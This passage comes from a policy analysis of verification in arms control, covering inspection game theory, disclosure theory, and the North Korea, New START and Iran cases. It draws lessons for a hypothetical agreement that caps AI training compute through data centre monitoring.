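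Avenhaus assumes that a false alarm harms a state less than a detected violation does. A deemed-violation rule would remove that difference, because an innocent failure would carry the full penalty of 6. If ten countries shared the 20,000 imaginary devices equally, each would expect ten innocent failures a year, so an honest country would be practically certain to have at least one. If the rule applied to every failed device and imposed the penalty once a year, an honest country would face it as surely as a cheating one, so the rule would not deter cheating.

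Applying the same penalty only to losses that remain unexplained after re-verification would restore deterrence. An honest country would then face the penalty in about 18% of years, and a cheating country in more than 80%. But the agreement would still produce about two unexplained benign losses a year across all ten countries, so a board that used this rule would need either much better re-verification or a much milder penalty.

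False alarms also hurt the inspector, who loses time and credibility. If the inspector can choose whether to verify and has made no commitment, this harm leads to some cheating. In Avenhaus's formula, the probability of a violation rises with the false-alarm rate, because false alarms make the inspector less willing to verify. Suppose that missing a violation instead of catching it harms the inspector ten times as much as a false alarm, and that inspections catch 90% of violations. The probability of a violation is then about 0.6% at a false-alarm rate of 5%, and about 3% at a rate of 30%.

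The inspector again does better by committing in advance. It announces a test and always applies it, choosing the lowest false-alarm rate that still deters cheating. A more sensitive test would add false alarms without preventing more violations. The IAEA's Board does not fit this model well, because it decides case by case how to respond. The model supports announcing the consequences of a lost camera in advance, but it does not favor any of the five rules, since each could be announced.

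The inspector must also decide how long to wait before raising an alarm. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, show that if the payoffs do not depend on when a violation is detected, the inspector need not raise an alarm until the last stage, because waiting brings more information. This favours waiting after an unexplained loss, but only where delay is harmless. *Timely inspection and deterrence* considers agreements that achieve their purpose only if inspectors detect a violation within a critical time. For a training run, that deadline is probably the end of the run.

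*Reasonable Doubt and Beyond* (Liu 2018) analyses a game in which the inspected party can spend effort on concealing evidence. In this game, an inspector who cares more about convicting the guilty may end up acquitting more people, both guilty and innocent. The game is simple and played only once, so the result is only a warning that behaviour can adapt in unexpected ways.

### When silence counts as an admission

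A board might reason that an innocent government would open its logs, so one that refuses must have something to hide. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately set out the conditions for this inference. Both considered sellers who know the quality of their goods and can prove it to buyers, and who may stay silent but cannot lie.

The same argument applies to a missing day of logs at a data centre. Suppose each party did 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 units of forbidden computing that day, all equally likely, and the inspector at first assumes the average of 2 for any party that stays silent. Parties with 0 or 1 do better by disclosing their logs. The silent parties now have 2, 3 or 4 units, so the inspector raises the assumption to 3, and parties with 2 disclose as well. The inspector then raises it to 3.5 and parties with 3 disclose, which leaves only parties with 4 silent,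 so the inspector can treat silence as proof of 4 units.

This conclusion would support something close to a deemed-violation rule for refusals. But it holds only if disclosure has no drawbacks for the party, the inspector knows that the party has the logs, and the logs are impossible to forge. Each condition could fail under an AI compute agreement.

Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that parties may stay silent when disclosure itself harms them. If opening the logs does harm equivalent to 1 unit in the example, parties with 0 and 1 still open them, but those with 2, 3 and 4 stay silent. If the harm is 2.5 units, nobody opens the logs, and the inspector learns nothing from silence. The inspector then could not distinguish a government that keeps its logs closed to protect military work from one that is hiding a forbidden run.

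Ronald Dye considered a different obstacle in 1985, that a party may have nothing to disclose. Suppose there are 100 parties, and fires or power failures have destroyed the logs of 50, regardless of what the logs would have shown. Of the other 50, those with 0, 1 or 2 units open their logs, while the 20 with 3 or 4 keep quiet and claim theirs were destroyed too. The inspector cannot tell which 50 of the 70 silent parties really have no logs, and would be badly wrong to treat all 70 as the worst case.

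An agreement could narrow this gap by requiring operators to keep copies of their logs at a second site. If two independent stores each had a 5% chance of losing a given day's record, the chance of both losing it would be 1 in 400, and the excuse that it was lost would be much harder to believe. Duplicates are less useful in a war or after a cyberattack, which could destroy both copies. They also don't help if the operator wrote false entries.

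These conditions matter for the burden-shifting rule. Missing a deadline for restoring confidence is stronger evidence of cheating when the party had the means to meet it and little to lose by doing so. It is much weaker evidence if meeting the deadline would have exposed secrets or if the required records no longer exist. The agreement could still call the missed deadline a breach, but to penalize poor record-keeping rather than because it shows what the chips did.

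### Access that exposes secrets

Disclosure can be risky enough to prevent an agreement between rival states. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the main obstacle to arms control is the monitoring it requires. Monitoring must reveal enough about a state's weapons to prove compliance, but not so much that it threatens the state's security. An inspector who can confirm that a base holds no forbidden missiles may also learn where to aim in a war. When no arrangement provides enough assurance at a tolerable risk, the two states will keep arming even if both would prefer a deal.

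In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) applies this argument to an imagined agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs and let each other monitor them. The same cluster of chips may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. To confirm that a run stayed below a threshold, a monitor might ask about network traffic and how heavily the chips were used. The answers could reveal which sites do national-security work and how quickly the country could mobilise its computing power. Daley also expects harmless-looking records to reveal more over time as AI analysis improves.

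Refusal is therefore harder to interpret at the sites that matter most. The operator of a commercial data centre with no military customers has little to lose from re-verification, so a refusal there would be quite suspicious. But at a site also used for intelligence work, an innocent government might refuse nearly as often as a guilty one. Daley proposes designing monitoring so that the inspected party can check what information leaves the building and confirm that it shows only whether the site is complying. He concedes that nobody knows whether this can work against a determined state.

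Coe and Vaynman's argument is better at explaining why agreements are rare than at predicting what a party will do after signing one. A government that has accepted inspectors has presumably judged the exposure tolerable, so a blanket claim of secrecy is less persuasive later. But that judgement can change if a site takes on military work or relations get worse, and the government may not tell the inspector about either.

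No calculation can settle how much doubt a government should accept. The formulas require estimates of the chance that the other side is cheating, the value of a successful violation and the harm of a false accusation, and governments will disagree about all three. Daley recalls the early 1963 negotiations for a complete ban on nuclear tests, when seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. Daley describes both numbers as political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

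## North Korea and New START: refusal treated as a breach

North Korea refused a special inspection in 1993, and Russia refused treaty inspections in 2022. Both times the other side declared a breach without proof that the refusing government was hiding a violation. The cases differ in most other ways. North Korea answered to an international board, and inspectors already had laboratory evidence against its declaration. Russia answered only to the United States, its treaty partner, which thought Russia was probably keeping to the treaty's main limit.

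### The plutonium that did not match

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, but its safeguards agreement took effect only in April 1992. A month later, North Korea declared that it had separated about 100 grams of plutonium, far too little for a bomb. It said the Radiochemical Laboratory, a reprocessing plant at Yongbyon, had done this in a single campaign in 1990, using damaged fuel rods from a small reactor nearby.

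*North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright, 1994) describes three ways in which inspectors' samples from the plant contradicted this account. Americium-241 builds up in plutonium as one of its isotopes decays, so the amount in a sample shows how long ago someone purified the plutonium. Samples from the cabinets where technicians handled the finished product indicated separate purification campaigns in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The share of plutonium-240 in the waste differed from the share in the declared plutonium, although both supposedly came from the same rods. The fuel also appeared to have been in use for longer than North Korea claimed, which would have produced more plutonium.

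In a Security Council briefing published by the IAEA (1993), Hans Blix, then the agency's Director General, compared the declared plutonium and the declared waste to two gloves that do not match. He said there should be two more gloves somewhere, but the analysis could not establish whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms. North Korea replied that waste from a small experiment in 1975 had mixed with the newer waste. According to Albright, some American and IAEA officials thought this might explain a few of the discrepancies, but not the measurements from the cabinets.

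The missing waste was easier to look for than the missing plutonium. Blix told the Council that a few kilograms of plutonium take up no more room than a fist, but separating each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. Satellite pictures showed two likely waste stores at Yongbyon. One was a building whose lower storey was hidden behind banked-up earth. Two IAEA officials had visited it in September 1992, before the agency had the pictures, and had seen what looked like a one-storey building with military equipment inside. The other was laid out like a nuclear waste site, and someone had recently covered it with soil and planted trees.

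### From request to finding in 51 days

On 9 February 1993 Blix formally requested a special inspection of both sites. North Korea answered that the sites were military and had no connection with nuclear work, and objected that the agency was relying on another country's intelligence. On 25 February the Board declared access essential and urgent and gave Blix a month to report back. In March North Korea cited a joint US and South Korean military exercise as a reason not to receive inspectors, and then announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Blix offered to discuss how to protect military secrets during a visit, but warned that without access he would have to report non-compliance.

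*Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) records two findings that the Board made on 1 April. The Board found North Korea in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement and found, under paragraph 19, that the agency was "not able to verify that there has been no diversion of nuclear material" to weapons. Blix had listed the articles that North Korea was breaking by denying access, and had presented the inability to verify as a result of those breaches. The Board therefore did not have to decide whether any plutonium was missing or how much.

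The Board made its finding 51 days after the formal request, which is quick for a body of 35 governments. But the discrepancies had emerged in July 1992, so by then the Board had nearly nine months of evidence and failed explanations. The case shows that a board can act on a refusal when it already has strong grounds for suspicion. It is weaker evidence of how a board would respond to a refusal that came without warning.

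If the hidden plutonium existed, the agency was also late, because North Korea would already have separated it and could have been only weeks from making bomb components. Albright put the possible amount at 6 to 13 kg, enough for one or perhaps two weapons.

China and Libya voted against the resolution, according to The Independent. In May, the Security Council called on North Korea to comply. In June, North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the treaty days before the withdrawal would have taken effect, but it still did not open the two sites.

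### What the 1994 unloading destroyed

North Korea now claimed a "unique status" because it had only suspended its withdrawal. It argued that it had to let inspectors service their cameras and seals but did not owe them full inspections. The IAEA rejected this and maintained that the whole agreement was still in force.

Between February 1993 and March 1994, monitoring cameras at the Radiochemical Laboratory stopped for certain periods, and inspectors found broken seals. The gap in monitoring was at least partly repairable, because reprocessing leaves radioactive traces in the plant. In the spring of 1994, inspectors took samples and mapped the gamma radiation at selected points. The early results gave no sign that the plant had processed recently irradiated fuel, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the Agreement Between the Agency and the Democratic People's Republic* (1994). North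 Korea had at first blocked some of this work but later allowed it as "a special exception" in view of its talks with the United States.

North Korea said the fuel in its small reactor was still the original core, loaded when the reactor started up in 1986. If so, only a few damaged rods had ever come out, and the reactor could not have supplied kilograms of hidden plutonium. But the reactor had shut down for at least 70 days in 1989, long enough for North Korea to have replaced some or all of the fuel. To find out whether it had, the IAEA wanted to set aside a few hundred rods from known positions as they left the core and measure them later.

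The rods' positions mattered because neutrons are more plentiful in the middle of a core than at its edge. If a rod has absorbed few neutrons, that may be normal after eight years at the edge. But if the rod came from the middle, it probably went in much later than 1986, replacing an older rod that was removed with its plutonium. An inspector who does not know where the rod sat cannot tell which explanation is right.

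The core could hold 8,120 rods in 812 channels. On 12 May 1994 North Korea told the IAEA that it had already begun unloading them, without the measures the agency had requested. Its operators put 40 rods from four channels into each basket. The agency had expected the job to take at least two months, but North Korea had a new unloading machine and, according to an IAEA official cited by Albright, ran it around the clock. By 27 May almost half the rods were out. On 2 June Blix reported that the agency had lost its chance to select rods.

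North Korea disputed this and proposed, in the IAEA's *Communications Dated 27 and 28 May 1994 Received from the Permanent Mission* (1994), that inspectors could reconstruct the core later. The operators' records would show which channels the rods in each basket had come from. Inspectors could then find a rod's position in its channel by measuring gamma rays at both ends of the rod and comparing the results with the calculated pattern of neutrons along the channel. Pak (1994), in *Letter Dated 6 June 1994 from the Permanent Representative*, added that IAEA inspectors confirmed the records every day. He also complained that when North Korea offered in early 1993 to let the agency check the fuel at refuelling, the agency said this would not resolve the discrepancies.

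The IAEA replied, in a statement Pak quotes, that the operators' records were "unverifiable". The objection was sound, because inspectors had not been there when the unloading began. The proposed measurements were also inadequate because they would place each rod where its radioactivity best fitted a calculated pattern, while the inspectors wanted to know whether the core's real history had followed the expected pattern. The loss is hard to explain as a misunderstanding, since the agency had told North Korea in February 1993 what it would need during a refuelling, and it found no technical or safety reason against any of the three alternatives it offered at the end of May.

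The IAEA called the situation irreversible. That is true of the fuel, but the reactor's graphite may still allow inspectors to recover part of the history. The graphite blocks around the fuel stay in the reactor, and neutrons gradually change the proportions of trace isotopes in them. *Verifying North Korea's Plutonium Production with Nuclear Archaeology* (de Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt, 2021) explains how inspectors could use graphite samples to estimate the total plutonium the reactor has made. Researchers have tested the method on graphite from a British reactor, but using it in North Korea would require access that inspectors have lacked since 2009. The same article puts North Korea's plutonium stock in 2020 at about 40 kg if no fuel left the reactor secretly before 1994, and about 46 kg if a full core did, a difference of roughly one bomb's worth.

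North Korea's unloading of its reactor is the closest nuclear parallel to an unverified day at a data centre. The IAEA was reasonably confident that nobody had diverted the unloaded rods, but it had lost the record of the reactor's earlier operation. An AI compute agreement could list the operations that erase this kind of record, such as deleting job logs or wiping a cluster's storage, and forbid them until an inspector has made a copy. Carrying out one of these operations before then would be a breach, whatever the logs contained.

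The Board responded on 10 June by finding that North Korea was continuing "to widen its non-compliance". It also suspended non-medical technical aid worth about $250,000 a year. North Korea left the IAEA three days later. The United States sought sanctions in the Security Council, but China and Japan opposed them. Former President Jimmy Carter then flew to Pyongyang, and the talks that followed led to the Agreed Framework of October 1994. North Korea froze its reactors and reprocessing plant in return for a promise of two modern power reactors.

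IAEA inspectors stayed at Yongbyon for eight years to monitor the freeze but never settled the question that had started the dispute. The IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002) reports 17 rounds of technical talks without progress on the key issues.

### From cut seals to the Security Council

The freeze collapsed after the United States announced in October 2002 that North Korea had admitted to a uranium enrichment programme. The consortium supplying fuel oil under the deal stopped deliveries, and North Korea said on 12 December that it would restart its facilities. Ten days later it began cutting seals and disabling cameras.

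| Date | Event | Days since the first seals were cut |
|---|---|---|
| 22 December 2002 | North Korea begins cutting seals | 0 |
| 26 December | The IAEA reports about 1,000 fresh fuel rods moved to the reactor | 4 |
| 27 December | North Korea orders the inspectors out | 5 |
| 6 January 2003 | The Board demands cooperation and warns of a further finding | 15 |
| 12 February | The Board finds "further non-compliance" and refers the case | 52 |
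| 9 April | The Security Council discusses the case | 108 |

The fuel-rod report comes from PBS (2002). The IAEA's February resolution passed by 31 votes to none, with Russia and Cuba abstaining (Aita, 2003). In it, as in 1993, the IAEA reported both non-compliance and an inability to verify. North Korea had announced its plans in writing, and inspectors were on site when it began carrying them out, so nobody had to infer what had happened to the monitoring.

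The Security Council moved more slowly, first sending the matter to experts (UN News, *Security Council refers IAEA letter on DPR of Korea to experts first*). When it met on 9 April, its members expressed concern but adopted no statement. RFE/RL (2003) reported that China and Russia had opposed a statement because they feared it would escalate the crisis. North Korea had given notice in January that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and its withdrawal is usually considered to have taken effect the day after the Council met.

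The IAEA estimates that turning plutonium in used fuel into bomb components takes one to three months. The Board ruled within that time, but the Council met after it had passed. The fuel unloaded in 1994 was still at Yongbyon and held about 25 kg of plutonium by Albright's estimate, enough for four or five weapons. De Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt date the fuel's reprocessing to 2003, and North Korea tested its first nuclear device in 2006. A faster ruling would probably have changed little, since the inspectors had already gone and the Council was unwilling to act.

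A board that took 52 days would be much too slow for the hypothetical data centre, whose 100,000 chips could pass a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP in about three days.

### Russia closes its bases

New START, a treaty that the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads and allowed each 18 inspections a year. In March 2020 the two governments agreed to pause inspections because of the COVID-19 pandemic. In August 2022 the United States gave notice that it wanted to resume them, and Russia promptly declared all its facilities temporarily exempt from inspection.

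Russia argued that American visa and travel restrictions kept its inspectors from reaching the United States, so inspections would be one-sided. The State Department denied this, saying that its sanctions over the war in Ukraine did not stop Russian inspectors from doing their work, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Conditions Talks on New START Inspections*. In November Russia also called off a meeting of the commission where the two sides discussed compliance, blaming the state of relations with Washington.

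The State Department told Congress in January 2023 that Russia was in noncompliance on two counts, for refusing inspections and for failing to hold the meeting. The treaty allowed temporary exemptions, but *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023) explains that Washington read that clause as covering specific conditions at specific facilities, and that Russia had named none. An AI compute agreement would need a similar limit on its exemptions. A flood could justify suspending inspections at one data centre, but a general complaint about sanctions should not justify suspending them across a whole country.

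The State Department separately recorded a concern about Russia's compliance with the warhead limit, rather than a finding of noncompliance, because it could not adequately verify the number of deployed warheads without inspections. It thought Russia was probably under the limit at the end of 2022, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Suspends New START*. The margin was thin, since Russia's last declaration, in September, had listed 1,549 warheads. But the department thought any excess earlier in the year would not have been militarily significant, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported.

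The United States could support its accusation because it treated Russia's refusal of inspections separately from whether Russia had exceeded the warhead limit. A deemed-violation rule would have required it to treat Russia as having broken the limit, which its own analysts thought unlikely. The refusal was also weaker evidence of cheating than North Korea's had been, because Russia was at war in Ukraine and had an obvious reason to keep American officials away from its bases, whether or not it had too many warheads.

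Russia rejected the finding and accused the United States of violations of its own. Its ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Antonov, said that arms control "cannot be isolated from geopolitical realities", according to DW. On 21 February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START, although the Foreign Ministry promised to stay within the treaty's numerical limits. The United States called the suspension legally invalid. It withheld its twice-yearly data on nuclear forces in March and stopped its routine notifications in June, describing both as reversible steps to bring Russia back into compliance.

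They did not work. The State Department's *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025) still could not certify Russian compliance and noted that Russia had failed to facilitate inspections since 2022. In September 2025 Russia offered to keep to the treaty's main limits for a year after it expired, but without verification. Donald Trump said this sounded like a good idea but apparently gave no formal reply in time, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

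### What the findings did not change

A refusal is easy to establish because the inspected government usually puts it in writing. None of the rulings against North Korea and Russia depended on finding a hidden weapon. The IAEA Board took 51 days to find North Korea in breach in 1993 and 52 days in 2003. The United States took almost six months to rule on Russia's refusal under New START, though part of that delay may be due to the schedule of its annual report to Congress.

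None of the findings reopened the closed sites either. North Korea usually allowed more access when it was bargaining with the United States. Examples include the inspections of spring 1994, the monitoring of the freeze, and an American visit to a suspected site at Kumchang-ri in 1999. The findings may have helped bring about some of those talks by raising the pressure on both governments. But the access that followed was narrower than the safeguards agreement required, and North Korea received something in return.

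Treating refusal as a breach may still deter some governments, although it failed to deter North Korea and Russia, which had both already refused when the findings came. A government that kept its sites open for fear of a finding would not appear in either case. The penalties were also small. North Korea lost a modest amount of technical aid, and Russia lost access to some American data. Neither case shows how a government would respond to a severe and certain penalty.

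A heavier penalty might also have driven North Korea and Russia out of their agreements sooner. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty after the Board demanded access but before the Board found it non-compliant. Russia suspended New START three weeks after the American finding, but it had been blaming the war and sanctions for months, so the finding may have been a cause, a pretext or neither.

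## Iran: partial, lost and refused monitoring, 2003 to 2026

Iran withdrew monitoring in steps in 2021 and 2022, whereas North Korea and Russia each shut inspectors out in one decision. In June 2025, Israeli and American bombing cut off most of the remaining monitoring, and Iran has kept inspectors away from the bombed sites ever since. The case provides a long record of how the IAEA's Board responds when monitoring fails gradually, and when the inspected state is only partly to blame.

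### The 2015 deal and its deadlines

In August 2002 an Iranian exile group revealed that Iran was secretly building a uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Enrichment uses centrifuges to raise the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The same centrifuges can make fuel for a power station or material for a bomb. Inspectors first visited Natanz in February 2003 and later uncovered 18 years of undeclared nuclear work.

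The Board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 and reported it to the Security Council in February 2006. Iran had been giving inspectors the wider access of an Additional Protocol since December 2003, but it stopped that month, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). The Council ordered Iran to halt some of its nuclear work and passed a series of sanctions when Iran did not, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

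In July 2015 Iran made a deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. Iran accepted limits on enrichment and much closer monitoring in return for the end of those sanctions. Inspectors regained their wider access and could also watch the workshops that make centrifuge parts, which ordinary safeguards do not cover.

The negotiators set deadlines to limit stalling. If the IAEA asked to visit a suspicious undeclared site, Iran had 14 days to resolve the agency's concerns, by opening the site or by other means. If that failed, a commission of the deal's eight participants had seven days to advise on a solution. This required five votes, and the Western participants held five, so Russia and China could not block a decision. Iran then had three days to carry out the solution, for a total of at most 24 days.

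A mechanism called snapback protected the penalty from a veto. Any other participant that believed Iran was seriously failing to meet its commitments could notify the Security Council. The old sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, which the United States, Britain or France could veto. Together, the access deadline and snapback came close to a burden-shifting rule with an automatic penalty.

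A 24-day delay is tolerable when inspectors are looking for uranium, because its traces are very hard to remove. In that time, the hypothetical data centre could perform eight times the computation allowed under the cap, and its operator could delete the logs in minutes.

The IAEA never took a dispute through the full 24 days. The United States withdrew from the deal in 2018, leaving the other Western participants one vote short. When Iran refused access to two sites in early 2020, the agency went to its Board instead. In June, the Board called on Iran to cooperate, and in August Iran agreed to open both sites. This was one of the few times a Board resolution on Iran led fairly directly to access.

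### Monitoring withdrawn in steps

After the United States reimposed its sanctions, Iran began to exceed the deal's limits on enrichment. On 23 February 2021 it also stopped applying the Additional Protocol. Inspectors could no longer visit undeclared sites at short notice, and the IAEA reported that it could not give credible assurance that Iran had no undeclared nuclear material.

Iran dropped modified Code 3.1 on the same day. This rule requires a state to send design information as soon as it decides to build a nuclear facility. The older version normally required it only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. The IAEA holds that no state can leave the newer rule on its own, so it considered this step, unlike most of the others, a breach. Britain, France and Germany drafted a resolution for the Board's meeting in March 2021, then withdrew it to leave room for talks.

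The cameras in the centrifuge workshops kept recording, but Iran held the footage and promised to release it only if the United States lifted sanctions. The IAEA could not establish how many centrifuges Iran was making, although the evidence might still exist. Western governments planned another resolution in September 2021 but dropped it when Iran agreed to prolong some of the monitoring, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *France Says IAEA Governors Must Help Send Strong Message to Iran*. IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi went to Tehran in November and told the Board on his return that the talks had "proved inconclusive" (*IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors*). The Board passed no resolution on Iran that year.

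In June 2021 an attack on a centrifuge workshop at Karaj, which Iran blamed on Israel, had already destroyed one of the agency's four cameras there. Iran later showed inspectors the remains, but the camera's recording was missing. Iran did not let the agency install replacements until December, after the United States had threatened to call a special Board meeting. In this small case, someone else had interrupted the monitoring, but Iran refused for six months to let inspectors restore it. Diplomatic pressure seems to have been enough to change its mind.

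On 8 June 2022 the Board finally passed a resolution, but it concerned unexplained uranium traces at undeclared sites, not the recordings. Iran responded by removing 27 cameras it had accepted under the 2015 deal, but left in place about 40 others that ordinary safeguards required. Grossi warned that within three or four weeks the IAEA would be unable to reconstruct what it had missed. Iran later allowed a few cameras back but kept their recordings too. The IAEA concluded that it had lost continuity of knowledge over Iran's centrifuge production and could not restore it, and four years later it still could not say how many centrifuges Iran had.

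The Board showed restraint because it enforces Iran's safeguards agreement, and most of this monitoring came from the 2015 deal or from an Additional Protocol that Iran had signed but never brought into force. Ending the monitoring broke a political bargain but not the safeguards agreement. As a result, the Board's resolutions dealt mainly with a programme that had ended some twenty years earlier, while inspectors lost track of machines that could produce bomb material in future. An AI compute agreement would have the same weakness if it put its most useful monitoring, such as access to job logs, in side arrangements that a party could leave at will.

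### The finding of 12 June 2025

In November 2024 the Board asked for a full assessment of the undeclared sites, which the IAEA delivered on 31 May 2025. The agency concluded that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at three places, Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad, which had belonged to an organised secret programme until the early 2000s. Iran had never credibly explained the uranium particles inspectors found at two of them. The agency could not tell whether the missing material had been used up, mixed with declared material or hidden.

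The Board voted 19 to 3 in favour on 12 June 2025, with 11 abstentions. China, Russia and Burkina Faso voted against, and Paraguay and Venezuela could not vote, according to AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025).

The Board made two separate findings in its resolution *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). It found that Iran's "many failures" since 2019 to cooperate fully and promptly over undeclared material and activities at several undeclared locations constituted non-compliance. It also found, under Article 19 of Iran's agreement, that the agency was "not able to verify that there has been no diversion" of material that should be under safeguards. It did not find that Iran had diverted anything. The Board added that the Director General's inability to give assurance raised questions for the Security Council, but it postponed the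 formal report to the Council.

The finding had little to do with the uranium that worried most governments. Iran then had an estimated 440.9 kg enriched to 60%, close to the roughly 90% used in weapons and enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. Inspectors still had access to the declared enrichment plants and had verified 432.9 kg of that stock. So when the Board declared that the agency could not rule out diversion, the agency knew almost exactly how much near-weapons-grade uranium Iran had, though it lost that knowledge the next day.

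### Whether the finding led to the strikes

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June. The United States, which had co-sponsored the resolution, bombed three of them on 22 June. The main evidence linking the finding to the strikes is their timing. Alvira (2026) writes in *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA* that the finding seemed to begin an escalation that culminated in the airstrikes. Iran has accused Grossi of partiality.

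The evidence against a causal link is stronger. Israel could not have planned a campaign of that size overnight. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said he had ordered preparations in November 2024 and first intended to strike in April. Donald Trump's 60-day deadline for a new nuclear agreement had also just expired. The European sponsors took no part in the attacks, and the sponsors' joint statement on the day of the vote, the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2025), called the finding an opportunity that Iran should seize.

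The finding therefore probably did not cause the strikes. Israel may have waited for it, though, because the Board's calendar was public and a formal finding made an attack easier to justify. Even this weaker link could affect an AI compute agreement, because governors who expect a rival to use a finding as a pretext for force have a reason to withhold it, even if the evidence is strong.

Iran responded to the vote by announcing a new enrichment plant, which it declared to the IAEA that day. Inspectors planned to visit the plant at Isfahan on 13 June, but the bombing prevented the visit, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). They have never seen the plant, and under modified Code 3.1 Iran should have given the agency its design long before.

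### After the bombing

The IAEA stopped inspections when the attacks began and, for their safety, withdrew all its inspectors by the end of June. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. In September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, agreed in Cairo on procedures for inspecting all declared facilities, including the bombed ones. Iran also promised to report on the damaged sites and the material in them, which its safeguards agreement already required it to do without delay.

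Iran let inspectors back into undamaged sites. Newsday reported that by February 2026 they had visited each one at least once, except a power plant still under construction. But Iran opened none of the bombed sites and never sent the report.

Meanwhile, Britain, France and Germany had triggered snapback in late August 2025. They had offered to delay it if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its uranium and resumed talks with the United States. They could not wait long, because the Security Council resolution behind the mechanism was due to end in October 2025, ten years after the deal's adoption. *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) contains the resolution's termination clause. The old sanctions returned on 28 September.

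Snapback worked in the sense that no veto could stop it. But Russia and China do not accept that the old resolutions are back in force, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement void. It is uncertain how much the inspectors lost when Iran did so, because by November it had taken no steps to implement the agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. Iran formally ended the agreement on 20 November, the day the Board passed another resolution demanding information about the uranium and the bombed sites.

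In February 2026 the agency told Iran that satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. The agency asked to visit, and Iran refused. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and all inspections stopped for a time.

In its June 2026 report, the IAEA could vouch for only one of Iran's declared facilities, the Bushehr power plant. It had no information on the size, composition or location of Iran's enriched uranium. Inspectors should normally check highly enriched material every month. According to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*, the agency believes that more than 200 kg of the uranium enriched to 60% remains at one site but cannot confirm this.

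| Resolution | For–against–abstaining | What the Board did |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | 30–2–3 | Pressed Iran to explain uranium traces |
| November 2024 | 19–3–12 | Censured Iran and asked for a full assessment |
| June 2025 | 19–3–11 | Found non-compliance and inability to verify |
| November 2025 | 19–3–12 | Demanded information on the uranium and the bombed sites |
| June 2026 | 21–3–10 | Recalled the finding and regretted the lack of access to declared material |
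| September 2026 | 23–3–8 | Reported Iran to the Security Council |

Support for action rose a little in 2026, but part of the Board's membership changes every year, so the votes do not prove that any government changed its mind.

The Board responded most directly to the refusal in its June 2026 resolution, where it treated the lack of access to declared uranium as part of Iran's "continued failure to remedy its non-compliance". It therefore added the new dispute to its 2025 finding and did not separately find that refusing inspectors after an attack is a breach. The resolution does not mention the attacks.

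The Board took about 15 months to report its 2025 finding to the Security Council, compared with less than five in 2005–06. In the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), the sponsors acknowledged the delay and argued that the Board had repeatedly put off a mandatory step and that its patience had never improved cooperation. The claim about cooperation is slightly overstated, because Iran did open its undamaged sites during the first months of delay, though it continued to refuse access to the bombed ones. The Arms Control Association considers action by the Council unlikely because Russia and China opposed the referral and both hold vetoes.

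The referral did not reopen the sites either. Inspectors visited Bushehr in mid-September, but in November Iran told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed under American threats of attack, according to the Associated Press (*Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). The agency still did not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant was or whether it held nuclear material.

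When the Board met that month, the four Western powers accused Iran of "stonewalling" (The Jerusalem Post, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 19 November). Russia, China and Iran called dialogue the only solution (Sputnik, *Russia, China, Iran Call Dialogue Only Way to Resolve Situation*, 2026). News reports of the debate mention no new resolution.

### Responsibility for the gap

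Israel and the United States bombed Iran in June 2025, which interrupted the monitoring record, and the inspectors left for their own safety. Iran is not to blame for that part of the loss. Blame for the following year and a half is much harder to assign, because Iran has refused to let inspectors restore the record, while the countries that bombed it have kept threatening to bomb it again.

Iran's ambassador to the IAEA set out the country's legal case on the day of the September vote. Najafi (2026), in *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, cites two rules from the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties that allow a state to suspend an obligation when it becomes impossible to perform or when circumstances fundamentally change. He argues that safe access to the bombed sites is impossible, and that the agency stopped work first for the same reason. He also objects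 that nobody has shown any diversion.

The 2025 finding was based on a failure to cooperate, so the objection about diversion does not answer it. The claim of impossibility is also weak, because the convention's rule concerns the loss of an object that performance requires, and much of the uranium apparently survives. Iran refused a visit to Isfahan while vehicles were using the tunnel entrance there. For the new enrichment plant, the agency offered to examine the design at the Tehran headquarters of Iran's atomic energy organisation, so that step would not have required inspectors to approach a bombed site. Najafi's claim that Iran has not suspended its obligations is hard to reconcile with the law of July 2025.

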